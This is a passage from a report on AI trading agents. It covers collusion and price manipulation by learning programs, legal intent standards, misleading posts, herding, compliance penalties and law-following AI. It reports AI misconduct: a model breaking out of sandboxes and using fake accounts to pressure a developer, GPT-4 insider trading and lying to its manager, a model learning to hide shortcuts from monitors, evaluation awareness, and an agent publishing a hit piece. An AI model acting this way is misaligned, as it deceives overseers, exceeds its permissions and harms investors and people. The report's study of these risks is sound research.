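Dou and colleagues respond that hedge funds often train programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. That solves the problem of time, but rival firms train their programs separately. Price triggers arose between programs that had learned against each other for millions of rounds, and it isn't clear that they would arise between programs that hadn't trained together. Learning bias looks more likely to survive separate training, since each program acquires it from unlucky results in its own learning.

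Goldstein's argument applies much less well to language models. Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems after reasoning that it was in a simulation, so a language model can judge whether a situation is real and be wrong. A model that suspects it is being tested might trade more carefully than it would with real money. Good behaviour in a simulated market is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in a real one for a language model than for a Q-learning program.

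#### Traders that follow instructions

Language models may also have less reason to collude. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o various roles in a simulated stock market, such as value investor (who looks for underpriced shares) or market maker. The agents kept to their roles even when doing so lost them money. Lopez-Lira concluded that language models try to follow their instructions accurately and do not inherently maximise profit.

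This finding is only partly reassuring. A user can give an agent a narrow objective by telling it to make as much money as possible. Some developers also tune language models directly on trading rewards, which restores the incentive that drives Q-learning. GPT-4o is also an old model. OpenAI's agents acted against Hugging Face despite instructions that ruled out what they did, after training that had sometimes rewarded cheating.

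Agents that follow their instructions can also distort prices. In one of Lopez-Lira's experiments, shares worth $28 started at $56, and the price stayed far above their value for all 15 rounds. When the shares started at $14, the price rose towards $28. Two of the eight agents had instructions to be optimistic, which may explain part of the difference. Like Wang and Saxena, Lopez-Lira worries that agents built on similar models will react alike.

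*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) directly compared Q-learning programs with language models. The programs acted as investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund, a decision that depends partly on what other investors will do. Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models took better account of the structure of the problem, but they formed different beliefs from each other, which made them less coordinated and harder to predict. This result is a reason not to assume that language models will collude as Q-learning programs do. It also suggests that agents may react less uniformly than Lopez-Lira fears, at least when they have to guess what others will do.

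The evidence so far shows that simple learning programs can collude and manipulate prices in suitable conditions. It does not show that they do so in real markets, or how often language models would.

### The law when nobody intended the result

Prosecutors usually prove manipulation by showing what a trader was trying to do. In 2015, at the first US criminal trial for spoofing, the programmer who built Michael Coscia's trading software testified that Coscia wanted it to place decoy orders. If a firm trains a learning program only to make a profit, investigators may find no request for decoy orders. The program's table would contain thousands of profit estimates.

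#### Intent in the United States, effects in Europe

The main US rules on manipulation depend on a person's state of mind. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans trading that moves a price if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. A violation of Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, requires an intent to deceive, although most courts also accept recklessness. In futures markets, the Commodity Exchange Act's ban on spoofing also depends on the trader's intent.

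A firm that only wanted its program to make money may meet none of these legal tests. Recklessness is the most promising basis for liability, because a firm that saw its program distort prices in testing and used it anyway knowingly took a risk. A firm that never tested for distortion is harder to hold liable, so the recklessness standard may discourage firms from testing.

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, an order counts as manipulation if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or to hold the price at an artificial level. A trader has a defence if it can show that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. Regulators can impose fines and other administrative penalties without proving intent, but the EU directive on criminal penalties for market abuse requires member states to criminalise only serious and intentional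 cases.

| Conduct | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Programs hold back without communicating | Antitrust law finds no agreement, and the orders are genuine | The same difficulty under competition law, and no obvious false signal |
| Programs push a price up and sell to those who follow | Requires proof of purpose, an intent to deceive or recklessness | An artificial price can be enough |
| A program places and cancels orders in a misleading way | The spoofing ban requires an intent to cancel when the order is placed | A misleading signal can be enough |

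The European approach therefore helps with manipulation more than with collusion. Regulators must still determine whether trading distorted a price, which is hard because any large order moves the price and nobody knows what the asset is really worth. Researchers can measure the distortion in a simulation only because they know the asset's value. If several firms' programs inflate a price together, each firm's orders may have been too small to do it alone.

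#### Is it collusion without an agreement?

Dou and Goldstein told Fortune that regulators have looked for communication between people because they believe people can't really keep up price-fixing without it. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, saying that traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing and each passes up a quick gain at the others' expense.

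In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent.

Brown's objection is strong where learning bias is the cause. Each program trades cautiously because large orders once went badly, and a regulator can hardly order a firm to take more risk. Dou and colleagues accept that some economists would not call this collusion. The objection is weaker for price triggers, where the programs' reactions make it costly to compete. Even there, Brown has a point about fault, since neither firm asked for the reaction or knew of it. The harm to other investors may justify changing how a market works, but not punishing the firms.

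#### The "black box" argument

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) argued early on, in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, that the law was unprepared. As Tsaknaki and colleagues summarise it, autonomous trading agents may create new forms of market abuse and challenge rules designed around human intent and accountability. The 2021 paper's subtitle refers to the "black box", a system whose workings people cannot readily interpret. If even the developer can't explain why a program placed an order, a court will struggle to infer anyone's intent from the order, and the threat of punishment will deter less.

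One reply is that the law can look at the people instead of the program. Someone chose the reward, decided what to test and deployed the program, and a court can ask whether those choices were reckless or careless. This works best when the firm had a warning, and less well when separately trained programs start colluding only once they trade in the same market.

Investigators can also test a program without understanding how it works. Dou and colleagues removed the last price from their simulation, ran it again, and showed that collusion depended on that price. An investigator could run the same kind of test on a firm's program if the firm had kept the version it used. The test is harder with language models because they can respond differently to identical inputs.

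Unlike a Q-table, a language model can leave written evidence of why it acted. Lopez-Lira's agents had to write down a reason for every order, and METR's investigators relied on written reasoning to work out why agents attacked Hugging Face. If an agent wrote that it was buying to mislead other traders, a regulator would have a useful record. But written reasons can misstate why a model acted, and a model's apparent intent does not establish what its owner intended.

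The gap in the law also matters for deliberate manipulation. WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation* quotes Michael Wellman, a University of Michigan professor who studies AI and economics, as saying "we would be foolish not to expect" people to manipulate markets with AI's help. A trader who hopes a program will manipulate the market could give it only a profit goal and later deny any bad intent. Where the law depends on intent, prosecutors would have to distinguish that trader from one who was honestly surprised by the manipulation, even though both gave the same instruction.

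## How misleading posts and shared news can move markets through agents

A Q-learning program can distort a price only through its orders, but an agent built on a language model can also write posts that may change what other investors think a share is worth. If the agent earns more when people believe it, training can make it less truthful, much as a profit goal can lead a program to collude.

### When misleading people pays

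In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience when selling products, campaigning for politicians and posting about the news. Each model wrote competing versions of a message based on a factual source, such as a product description or a news article, under instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the versions and chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the versions that most of these people preferred. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the comments.

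The simulated audience saw the messages but not the sources, so it could not penalise made-up claims. The table shows the results for the second variant. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Selling | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
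| Campaigning | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaigning | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Posting | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Posting | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but the starting rates were low. The paper's most striking figure, a 189% increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some of the invented details were also minor. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78, and one advertisement described a watch case as silicone when the source didn't mention the material.

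The results also depend on how the simulated audience is described. When El and Zou used age, income and education instead of biographies, misleading sales claims still rose, by 18% on average, but campaign disinformation did not. The gain in persuasiveness looks more reliable. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models, real people preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted.

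In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting tool with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in every submission. The agent, MJ Rathbun, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw, submitted a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). It later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

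Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reports that the person running the agent came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) had objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. An agent did publish the attack, but it is unclear how far it chose to do so by itself.

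False information about the case then reached the news. According to The Shamblog, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica used AI that fabricated quotes. An agent that relied on news sites could have treated those quotes as real.

### A trading agent that also posts

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether a trading agent would learn to mislead other traders if its only goal was profit. He replayed real orders from the Nasdaq exchange in a simulated market and added two traders. One was a reinforcement learning agent that could post on a simulated social media feed, and the other traded on the mood of that feed. They affected each other as follows:

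1. About every 30 seconds, the learning agent looks at its holdings and the order book and produces two numbers. The first sets how many shares to buy or sell, and the second sets the tone of a post.
2. Software turns the second number into words such as "extremely negative" and asks Llama 3.2, a small language model, to write a post in that mood.
3. The post joins a feed of other posts, which Llama has written about the replayed orders.
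4. About once a minute, the second trader takes a random sample of the feed. A separate program labels each post positive, neutral or negative, and the trader buys or sells according to the prevailing mood.
5. The second trader's orders can move the price, which changes the value of the learning agent's portfolio. The percentage change in that value is the agent's reward.

Byrd did not tell the learning agent to mislead anyone, nor did he tell it what its two numbers did. He compared this market with a version in which both traders were active but the learning agent did not post. Posting raised the agent's average daily profit by 50%, from about $533 to $803. Its profit rose for seven of the nine securities he tested, and the second trader's losses grew by 14%.

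Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence prices through its posts, but he infers this from the profits and does not show how the tone of the posts related to the agent's trades. He compares its behaviour to a pump and dump, in which someone talks up a share they own and then sells it. The United States has treated this as securities fraud since at least 1934.

The experiment makes manipulation look easier than it would be in practice. It covered only five days of trading, and Byrd measured profit over the same hour of data that the agent had trained on. That matters because in an earlier test without the second trader, the agent made over $500 a day on familiar data but only about $20 on data it had not seen. Profits also varied widely between trials, and he reports no test of whether the 50% gain could be due to chance.

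The second trader was an unusually easy target because it followed a fixed rule and couldn't learn to distrust the feed. But its losses grew by only about $2 a day while the learning agent gained about $270, so most of the extra profit must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the replayed orders. The traders behind those historical orders couldn't react either. Byrd suggests replacing the second trader with one that learns when to ignore the feed.

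Byrd's experiment is still useful because nobody suggested manipulation. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, by contrast, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested directed misuse by instructing language models to promote a new digital token and sell it to their followers.

### How easily posts persuade people

Byrd's second trader checked the feed every minute and acted on whatever it found there, but people are harder to reach. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

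Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale combining three questions, the covert effect was probably real but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

Part of the reason is that few conversations gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% still never encountered the subject. The arguments also had little effect when the chatbot did make them, perhaps because they were so brief, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing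 to keep using it.

A false post about a share would face fewer of these obstacles. Investors who open a feed about shares are already looking for opinions on them, so a manipulator doesn't have to wait for the topic to come up. The effect can also be brief, since someone who wants to sell at an inflated price may need others to believe a story for only an hour. Velez and colleagues found a larger effect among people who had a suitable conversation in the previous 24 hours, though that comparison can't establish cause and effect.

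Unlike participants in an opinion study, however, investors risk their own money, which gives them a reason to check a story. The experiment also covered only one political issue, and the participants knew they were in a study. Still, it suggests that occasional hints from an agent would persuade few people, while an agent that openly argues for a share could persuade many.

False reports moved prices long before AI agents existed. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about $136 billion within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the story. Many observers suspected that programs scanning the news for alarming words like "explosion" had done much of the selling. A language model can also follow an argument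 about what a company is worth, so a manipulator can mislead it with a plausible argument as well as a shocking headline.

### Why agents make the same mistakes

A false story moves a price most when many traders act on it together. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set out when mistakes cancel out and when they add up. They split each agent's order into two parts. The first responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and pushes the price in the right direction. The second is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or a news story. For N agents, the variance of the average of this second part is:

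$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{r})=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^{2}}{N}+\rho\,\sigma^{2}$$

Here σ² is the variance for a single agent, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as more agents join, because one agent's mistaken purchase offsets another's mistaken sale. The second term doesn't depend on N, so adding agents doesn't remove it.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. A single model's variance was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain no matter how many models were averaged. If those figures held for 100 agents, the variance of their average would be about 0.0101, nearly 50 times the 0.00021 expected if the agents were independent.

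More capable models acted more alike, and it made no clear difference whether two models came from the same company. If this holds generally, a regulator can't solve the problem by asking firms to use different suppliers. Each firm also has a reason to pick the most capable model, even if the market would be safer with more variety. The evidence is thin, though, because the 21 pairs compared all came from seven models.

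#### Accurate and misleading information

The researchers then put language models into a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Each agent received an estimate of the true value. As the researchers replaced more of the random traders with language models, the price followed the true value more closely. Acting alike helped here because the agents' information was right.

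In another version, every agent also received eight comments per round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the models still traded correctly. When all eight claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, the models often traded the wrong way. For example, if the price is $100 and the estimate is $120, an agent should buy, but one that believes the comments would put the value below $100 and sell.

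When only language models traded, the misleading comments made the average pricing error five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

The test was severe because the comments were unanimous, reached every agent in every round and included instructions to trade on the lower value. The experiment therefore measured obedience as well as gullibility. Real investors see conflicting views, and some would profit by trading against the error.

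### Why the herding experiments disagree

Other experiments suggest that language models are more independent than people. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four language models. Participants traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each could see what earlier traders had done and had a private clue to the asset's value that was right 70% of the time.

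Across two versions of the experiment, the models followed their own clues in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models traded the same way regardless of their clues in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people.

This independence came partly from a mistake. A bad clue means the asset has a 30% chance of being worth 100, so many of the models simply valued it at 30. In one session, after four sales had helped push the price down to 15.52, an agent with a bad clue still wanted to buy because the price was below 30. It overlooked that the earlier sales probably reflected other traders' bad clues.

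In the version of the experiment where herding could be profitable, the models never herded until Hansen and Lee told them when following others would increase their payoff. They then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Firms that tune models for profit may therefore bring back the herding that the untuned models avoided.

The fund-withdrawal experiments comparing Q-learning programs with language models suggest that the type of agent is another cause. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) report that the Q-learning investors all withdrew even when the fund was sound. Programs that stayed in sometimes lost everything, while withdrawing brought a small, certain payment, so the programs developed the same kind of learning bias that made trading programs too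 cautious in noisy markets.

In an experiment, language models never withdrew from a sound fund. When the fund was in a middling state, where it made sense to stay if others stayed and to leave if others left, some models stayed and others withdrew. Their instructions, which Anand (2025) showed in a presentation, were to maximise their return, but a model with that goal could still expect either outcome. When the researchers gave each model its own imprecise clue about the fund's health, the models' expectations converged and they acted alike.

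| Experiment | Information | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, language models | Unanimous misleading comments | Comments said to trade on a lower value | Many agents made the same error |
| Hansen and Lee, language models | Different private clues and a record of past trades | Rules of the game, with advice on herding in one version | Little herding without the advice, much more with it |
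| Anand and colleagues, language models | The same facts about the fund | Maximise return | Agreement when the facts were clear, a split when they were not |
| Anand and colleagues, Q-learning | Results of past decisions | None, only a reward | Everyone withdrew |

The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. Hansen and Lee counted an agent as herding only if it set aside its own information to follow other traders. In the misleading-comments experiment, the agents reached the same wrong answer from the same text without following each other. Shared errors of this kind can move a price as far as herding can.

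Language models seem to act alike when their information points clearly to one action, and to differ when the information is unclear or each model has a different clue. If so, the most dangerous case is a convincing false story that reaches many agents at once. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market (where people bet on future events) in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Ren and colleagues describe another study, in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions or background material.

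Nobody has yet established which behaviour dominates in live markets. Economists can measure how strongly traders crowd onto the same side of the market, but Ren and colleagues found no study that applied these measures to live trading by agents. Brokers that offer dedicated agent accounts, such as Robinhood, already have the records such a study would need.

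## Building legal and ethical limits into an agent's goals

Most of the trading programs described so far harmed other investors because their scores did not count that harm. One remedy is to include it in the score. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets*, a factsheet from the Dutch financial regulator, describes a best case in which trading agents have built-in constraints that make manipulation difficult. It also warns that self-learning models can find loopholes when their targets are too narrow or their guardrails too weak. A developer can build in a constraint by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward, or by training a language model to recognise and refuse illegal acts.

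### Putting a price on violations

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each violation that the developer's software detects:

$$\text{score} = \text{profit} - \lambda \times \text{detected violations}$$

Here λ is the profit subtracted for each detected violation. Suppose lawful trading earns 10, manipulation earns 14 and λ is 5. If the software detects every violation, manipulation scores 14 − 5 = 9, so the agent learns to trade lawfully. If it detects only 60% of violations, manipulation scores 14 − 0.6 × 5 = 11 on average, so the agent learns to manipulate.

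Manipulation brings in an extra 4, so the penalty works only if λ times the detection rate is more than 4. When λ is 5, the software has to catch more than 80% of violations. Doubling λ would lower that threshold to 40%, so a very large penalty seems like an easy solution.

However, detectors also flag some lawful trading. If the software wrongly flags 10% of it, a λ of 100 reduces the score for lawful trading to 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0, which is no better than doing nothing. A developer who wants a useful product therefore has a reason to keep λ low.

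The average detection rate can also be misleading. The software might catch 60% of violations because it always recognises one kind of manipulation and never recognises another. An agent that learns by trial and error will tend to settle on the second kind, which scores the full 14. The detection rate the developer measured before training may then be much higher than the rate after it.

### A spoofing detector in the reward

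In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested this approach with a very accurate detector. Spoofing is hard to define in code because each order can be acceptable on its own, so he trained a neural network to recognise the overall pattern. He wrote a program that spoofed on purpose and ran it in a simulated market with about 1,000 other traders. He collected 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, about 3% of them from the spoofer.

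The network learned to score each sequence from 0, for honest trading, to 1, for spoofing. Its only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. On sequences it had not trained on, it missed one of roughly 17,000 spoofing cases and raised 36 false alarms.

Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning program whose reward was its trading profit minus small transaction costs. It learned to spoof without anyone asking it to. He tried to prevent this in two ways:

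- Reward shaping multiplies the profit by 1 minus the spoofing score. If a sequence has a score of 0.9, a profit of $100 counts as only $10.
- Action reranking applies when the program chooses its next action. The software calculates what the spoofing score would be after each possible action, and makes the suspicious ones less likely.

The table shows daily averages. The last column covers fast traders who predict prices from the order book, the main victims of spoofing.

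| Program | Spoofing score | Program's profit | Order-book traders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | $517 | $1,654 |
| Q-learning, unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Q-learning, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Q-learning with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Q-learning with action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Both methods cut the spoofing score by at least 90% and cost the program about two-thirds of its profit. Byrd concludes that the guided programs remained profitable without learning to spoof.

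The other traders' losses cast some doubt on this. The losses fell sharply but were still about 50 times as large as when the honest program traded. Some of the difference may come from lawful strategies that the honest program's simple rules didn't allow. But Byrd measured spoofing with the same network that guided the training, so a program that had found a form of spoofing the network didn't detect would have looked honest. He acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only what the network detects, and suggests combining several detectors.

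In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) later developed this idea into a proposal for compliance modules that run alongside each trading model. The modules would enforce rules within milliseconds, and developers could also use them in training. When a rule changed, a firm could replace the module without rebuilding the model.

### Penalties that teach concealment

The formula counts only detected violations, so an agent can raise its score by breaking fewer rules or by getting caught less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a case of the latter. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning.

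The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google warns that the drop did not mean the model took fewer shortcuts, and cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same mistake could be harmful in trading. If an agent writes that it is placing an order to mislead other traders, penalising that statement might remove it without stopping the order, and investigators would lose the kind of evidence that METR used in the Hugging Face case. It is safer to penalise the order itself. But if the developer finds bad orders only by reading the agent's reasoning, the agent may still learn to write less.

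### Knowing a rule and obeying it

Unlike a Q-learning program, which can respond only to penalties, a language model can often tell that an action is illegal because its training data includes a great deal of text about the law. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, showed that this knowledge does not ensure that a model obeys the law.

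*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 acted as a stock trader for a company that needed better results. The model received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, which means trading on important information that the public doesn't have. In many runs, it made the trade anyway and then consistently hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had instructed it to use the tip or to lie.

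The researchers designed the scenario to put the model under pressure, so the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Newer models have not become steadily more honest, however. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often followed instructions to lie. GPT-4, by contrast, had lied without being told to.

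An incident involving the earlier Mythos 5 is more like the GPT-4 experiment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Training an agent to follow the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Refusing illegal orders addresses directed misuse, and rejecting illegal ways of carrying out lawful orders addresses undirected harm.

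The alternative they warn against is an "AI henchman", which breaks the law when doing so helps its user and it expects to get away with it. An agent trained on the λ formula behaves much like this, since it manipulates whenever the expected penalty is too small.

Earlier proposals usually had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead have the agent work with the law as written. Before acting, it would find the relevant statutes and court decisions and judge whether its plan would violate them. It would also track changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

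Language models already have much of the legal ability they would need. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note how quickly OpenAI's models improved at law school exams. In 2022, the highest grade GPT-3.5 got was a B, but by 2025 the newer o3 was getting several A+ grades. Getting a model to act on its legal knowledge is harder. The original proposal acknowledges that current training methods offer no strong guarantee of this, even when the developer wants a law-abiding agent.

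O'Keefe and colleagues also want the law to impose duties on agents directly, without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that are not legal persons. The people behind an agent would still be responsible for making sure it follows the law.

#### Why the law rather than ethics

A developer could train an agent to follow ethical principles instead, but people would disagree about which ones. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Google's image generator, which in 2024 depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, leading critics to accuse the company of imposing its politics. They argue that democratically enacted laws can more legitimately bind everyone, and that courts can settle disputes about what the laws mean.

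The drawback is that some harmful conduct is legal. For example, a program could collude without any agreement and still comply with US antitrust law. An ethical rule to fill this gap is difficult to write. A ban on profiting at other investors' expense would be far too broad, since it would also cover honest trading on better information. A narrower rule would have to describe the trading pattern the developer wants to prevent, which raises the problem of detection again.

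#### When the law is unclear

Many laws are vague, and courts sometimes disagree about them, so an agent that relied on its own reading might reach an odd conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule. Its prediction could not count on hiding evidence or bribing a judge, since neither would make the conduct lawful.

This method has limits too. Some legal questions, especially those about government, are unlikely to reach a court. The workshop's participants pointed out that judges often omit some of their reasoning from written opinions, which makes the opinions less useful as data. Designers must also decide whether an agent should follow a statute's exact words or its purpose.

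An agent that refused to take any legal risk would turn down a lot of lawful work. People also tend to resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore give priority to the most important laws rather than insisting that an agent obey every law perfectly. The priority laws include central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic law on compensating people for harm.

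They are most confident that the law should require agents to be law-following when those agents exercise government power, because officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. They are unsure when it should require this of private agents, so their argument does not settle whether the requirement should apply to a saver's trading agent.

#### When the law depends on the country

A customer in one country can use a model hosted in a second to trade on an exchange in a third. The legal consequences of similar conduct may also vary by place, as with misleading orders in the European Union and the United States.

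Kurshan and colleagues' compliance modules could help because a firm could install a different one for each region. Someone would still have to decide which countries' laws applied to a given trade. Applying the strictest rule everywhere would be simpler, but the agent would then refuse trades that are lawful where they would take place. Developers would also have to test the agent separately on each legal system, because an agent that reasons well about US law may reason badly about European law.

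#### When the law depends on intent

Spoofing shows why intent is the hardest of the three problems. The US ban depends on whether the trader meant to cancel the order, so an agent would have to assess its own purpose to comply.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention can be treated as a plan, or a disposition to pursue some result, without settling whether the agent has feelings or experiences. Courts could infer it from several kinds of evidence:

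- the instructions that the developer and user gave the agent
- how the developer trained it
- the reasoning that it wrote down
- studies of the model's inner workings

Intent would sometimes be easy to infer. If an agent repeatedly tried to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to its user, few people would object to saying that it intended to get the money. A Q-learning program that has drifted into spoofing provides much weaker evidence of intent because it produces no written reasons. Training mistakes like Google's could also weaken the evidence from language models.

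There may also be no law against a harmful action. Byrd notes that US regulators' guidance for futures markets does not count reckless trading as spoofing, so a program that spoofs by accident may not break the ban. An agent that followed only the letter of this rule could ignore the effect of its orders as long as it did not plan to cancel them. A developer could prevent this by training the agent to meet a stricter standard than the law, such as avoiding any pattern of orders that is likely to mislead.

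### Does training change what agents do?

The clearest recent evidence that it does comes from Anthropic, which gave its models tasks in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the results, which Anthropic released in November.

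| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The behaviour fell by more than 90%, and two newer models show almost the same rate. This matters beyond specialist users because the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The figures don't show which part of the training caused the drop. More capable models may also need outside files less often because they can finish more tasks as intended.

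#### Models that recognise a test

The improvement may partly reflect better recognition of tests. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for signs of this awareness using tools that examine a model's internal activity. It had a judge score each record of an automated behaviour test from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even of whether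 it makes the behaviour better or worse.

Suppose Mythos 5.2 had recognised 90% of the sandbox scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them. All of its violations would then have come from the other 10%, where its rate would have been 31%, not far below the 39% for Mythos 5. There is no evidence that this happened, and the 43% figure can't be used to correct the sandbox result because it comes from different tests.

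Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may take liberties it wouldn't take in real use, as Mythos 5 did in its break-in.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organizations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested. Researchers could investigate this by running the same scenarios with and without the clues that reveal a test.

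#### Looking at past conduct

Another approach is to search the records of what models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth break-in to the three the company disclosed in July. The first search had missed this break-in, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including tests, training runs and agents' logs. Its software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as serious as the four. This makes a large number of undiscovered break-ins less likely. But the search first looked for signs of internet access and relied on one of the company's own models to judge the results.

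Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 was similarly reassuring. Anthropic found no openly malicious actions and no long-running deception, although an outside partner saw the model exploit a sandbox weakness to read files it wasn't meant to reach. Even if the sandbox results carry over fully to real use, a rate of 3.1% is about one scenario in 32. An agent that runs continuously could soon face 32 tempting situations, so developers also need to limit what it can reach when its training fails.

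## Limiting what an agent can access, spend and sign

Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to buy a train ticket from London to York for Friday, for at most £80. The agent can read the traveller's calendar and email, browse the web and pay by card. Even a well-trained agent may overpay, buy from a fraudulent shop or send private emails to a stranger. The software around it can block many of these errors, whatever their cause, by limiting what the agent can access and spend.

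### Prompt injection

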